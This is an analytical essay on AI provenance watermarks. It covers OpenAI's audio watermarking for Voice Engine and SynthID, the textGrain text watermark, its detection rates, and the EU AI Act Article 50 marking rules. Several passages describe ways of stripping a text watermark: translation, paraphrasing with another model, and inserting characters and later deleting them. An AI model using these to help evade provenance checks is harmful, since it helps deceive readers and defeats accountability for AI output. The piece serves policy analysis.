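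The same model could help someone impersonate a politician or get past a bank's voice check. OpenAI chose not to release it widely, citing the risks in an election year, and said this was in line with "our voluntary commitments". Those presumably include the White House commitments, which may therefore have affected what OpenAI released as well as what it marked. Partners had to get the original speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and they couldn't let individual users create their own voices.

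OpenAI listed a watermark among these safeguards but published very little about it. In May 2024, it described its audio watermarking as an invisible signal that "aims to be hard to remove", which is a goal, not a test result. In the same post, it gave detection rates for its image classifier but none for audio. In its 2024 posts on Voice Engine, OpenAI didn't say how often the watermark detector made mistakes, which edits the mark could survive, whether the mark named OpenAI or the model, or whether outsiders had any way to check a recording.

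### Did the public products carry the mark?

Custom voices were only one use of Voice Engine. OpenAI had already put the model into public products, where it generated speech in preset voices based on recordings of professional actors.

| Product | Who could use it by the end of 2024 | Model | What OpenAI's 2024 posts on Voice Engine disclosed about a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original Voice Mode, from September 2023 | The public | Voice Engine | Nothing specific to this product |
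| Text-to-speech API, from November 2023 | Any developer | Voice Engine | Nothing specific to this product |
| Custom voices, tested from late 2023 | Selected partners | Voice Engine | The audio had a watermark |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, from 2024 | ChatGPT users | GPT-4o | Nothing specific to this product |

OpenAI wrote in the March post that it used watermarking "to trace the origin of any audio generated by Voice Engine", which could settle the matter if "any audio" is taken literally. The phrase would then include speech from the API and from ChatGPT's original Voice Mode, since Voice Engine generated both.

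The context, however, suggests that the watermarking sentence refers to the limited preview. The sentence comes at the end of a list of conditions for partners, and OpenAI mentioned the watermark again in June, right after describing the partners' rules. In the May post, it called Voice Engine "our custom voice model" and said it was in a limited research preview. OpenAI seems to have used the name for the preview when it discussed safeguards and for the underlying model when it discussed products.

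OpenAI may also have watermarked its public speech without announcing it. But when it looked back in May 2026 on its earlier work, the only audio watermark it mentioned was again the one in Voice Engine.

### Does the audio point stand?

The study's criterion required marked audio from a public model, but in June 2024 OpenAI wrote that Voice Engine was "not widely available yet". If only the partners' audio carried the watermark, OpenAI had marked a model's private output but not its public output. That wouldn't meet the criterion as written, though it would be a sensible place to start, since a cloned voice can deceive people in ways that a stock voice can't.

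OpenAI has a better defence under the White House promise itself. The promise exempts the default voices of AI assistants, apparently including ChatGPT's, and any system introduced before the company developed its watermark.

The exemption for assistants' voices fits the text-to-speech API poorly, because developers could use the API to read blog posts aloud on their own websites, where a listener might have no idea that the voice came from OpenAI. The timing exemption might apply, because OpenAI launched the API four months before the March post about the watermark. But OpenAI hasn't said when it finished developing the watermark, and the partner tests had begun by late 2023.

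Even if both exemptions applied, they would only excuse OpenAI from marking its public audio. OpenAI could then have received the point by default, as companies without audio products did, but Wang and colleagues gave it the point for having a watermark.

On balance, the evidence is against awarding the point, because the post the researchers cited shows a watermark only in a restricted preview. Without the point, OpenAI's provenance score would have been 75% and its total 24 out of 30, level with Anthropic.

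Still, taking the point from OpenAI alone would have been inconsistent, since Meta got its audio point on weaker evidence.

### What changed for audio in 2026

OpenAI filled most of this gap on July 31, 2026, when it announced that supported audio from ChatGPT and the API now carried SynthID, the Google DeepMind watermark it had adopted for images in May. The supported audio included speech from GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) had announced the models on July 8, so they were in public use for about three weeks before OpenAI reported the watermark.

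GPT-Live speaks in predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. The White House had exempted this kind of assistant voice, so OpenAI now marks audio that its promise probably didn't cover.

OpenAI's public verification tool can check for the mark, but OpenAI says it may miss the mark in very short or heavily modified clips and generally works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds. A scammer's voice message could easily be shorter than 10 seconds, or reach the victim over a poor phone line.

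Images carry metadata as well as a watermark, but OpenAI lists only the SynthID watermark for audio. If editing destroys it, the tool has nothing else to detect. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for the audio check. The tool's listed signals also don't include the old Voice Engine watermark, so the public still has no evident way to check the audio that earned OpenAI its point.

### Why OpenAI held back its text watermark

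OpenAI had a working text watermark by August 2024, when it updated the post that the researchers later cited. OpenAI called the method "highly accurate" and said it held up against local changes such as paraphrasing. The watermark was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as translating it, rewording it with another AI model, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between every word and then deleting the characters. OpenAI thought bad actors could easily evade the watermark in these ways.

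OpenAI was already attaching easily removable metadata to images, so easy evasion can't have been its whole reason for holding back the text watermark. It gave two reasons that apply more strongly to text. The watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, particularly non-native English speakers. And even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of writing.

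OpenAI was also looking into signed metadata for text, which it said would have no false positives. But the work was at an early stage, and OpenAI had prioritized images, video and audio, which it said many people considered riskier. OpenAI was free to make that choice under the White House commitment.

### What EU law changed

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI in the European market to mark their output, including text, in a way that software can detect. The transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, as copied on the Dutch site 1848.

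Providers of systems already on the market got more time, until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces the extension to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Companies didn't have to label content published before August, according to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

The Commission also published a Code of Practice on how companies can meet the marking and labelling rules. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 binds companies either way. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, signatories may use the code's measures to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the European AI Board have assessed it positively. The code is also more specific than the White House promise. It doesn't require watermarks in computer code or in outputs shorter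 than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

OpenAI announced its support for the code on June 11 in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). It added the audio watermark two days before Article 50 took effect. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published the day it added the watermark, presented the move to audio as part of the company's support for the code. The law may have hastened the audio watermark too, although OpenAI had already been expanding its marking of images and didn't limit the audio mark to Europe.

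OpenAI described its text watermarking as a response to the EU's AI Act in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5. It planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could turn the watermark on, but it was off by default. By November, OpenAI's help page listed the watermark as present in ChatGPT's text in the EU.

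Information Age, an Australian technology publication, had reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to apply their text marks worldwide, and that some people had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over Anthropic's plan. OpenAI's narrower rollout may provoke less of that reaction, but most of the text ChatGPT writes outside the EU will have no mark.

### How well the text watermark works

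OpenAI calls its method textGrain. A language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one at random. textGrain creates several adjusted versions of those probabilities, each favouring different tokens, and a secret key determines which version the model uses. The versions average out to the original probabilities, which should keep the writing from drifting towards particular words. A detector with the same key checks whether a passage contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce.

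A simplified example with invented numbers shows why watermarks are harder to detect in short passages. Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between two equally likely words, and the watermark raises the favoured word's probability to 70%. After 100 choices, a marked passage would contain about 70 favoured words and an unmarked one about 50. A detector that flagged passages with at least 62 favoured words would catch about 97% of marked passages and wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked ones. With only ten choices, the threshold would have to be nine favoured words to keep false positives near 1%, and the detector would catch only about 15% of marked passages.

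OpenAI's actual results follow the same pattern. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector did much worse on mathematics, where a model has fewer ways to word a correct answer.

Detection rates also varied by language, from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish in OpenAI's test of all 24 official EU languages, again with 1% false positives. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60%, which improved detection in those languages.

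The drop to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 description of a watermark that could withstand paraphrasing. The methods and tests may differ, so the new figure doesn't disprove the earlier claim, but it suggests that a student or propagandist could defeat the current watermark with modest effort.

OpenAI's worry about false accusations also still applies. If a university checked 10,000 essays written without AI, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Even a correct flag wouldn't show how much of an essay ChatGPT wrote. A student who had asked it only to correct their grammar could be flagged along with one who had asked it for the whole essay. OpenAI had raised this risk for non-native English speakers.

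For now, OpenAI restricts the text detector to approved researchers and similar institutions, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. This precaution is reasonable, but it leaves ordinary readers in the EU unable to check for the watermark. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, said he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*).
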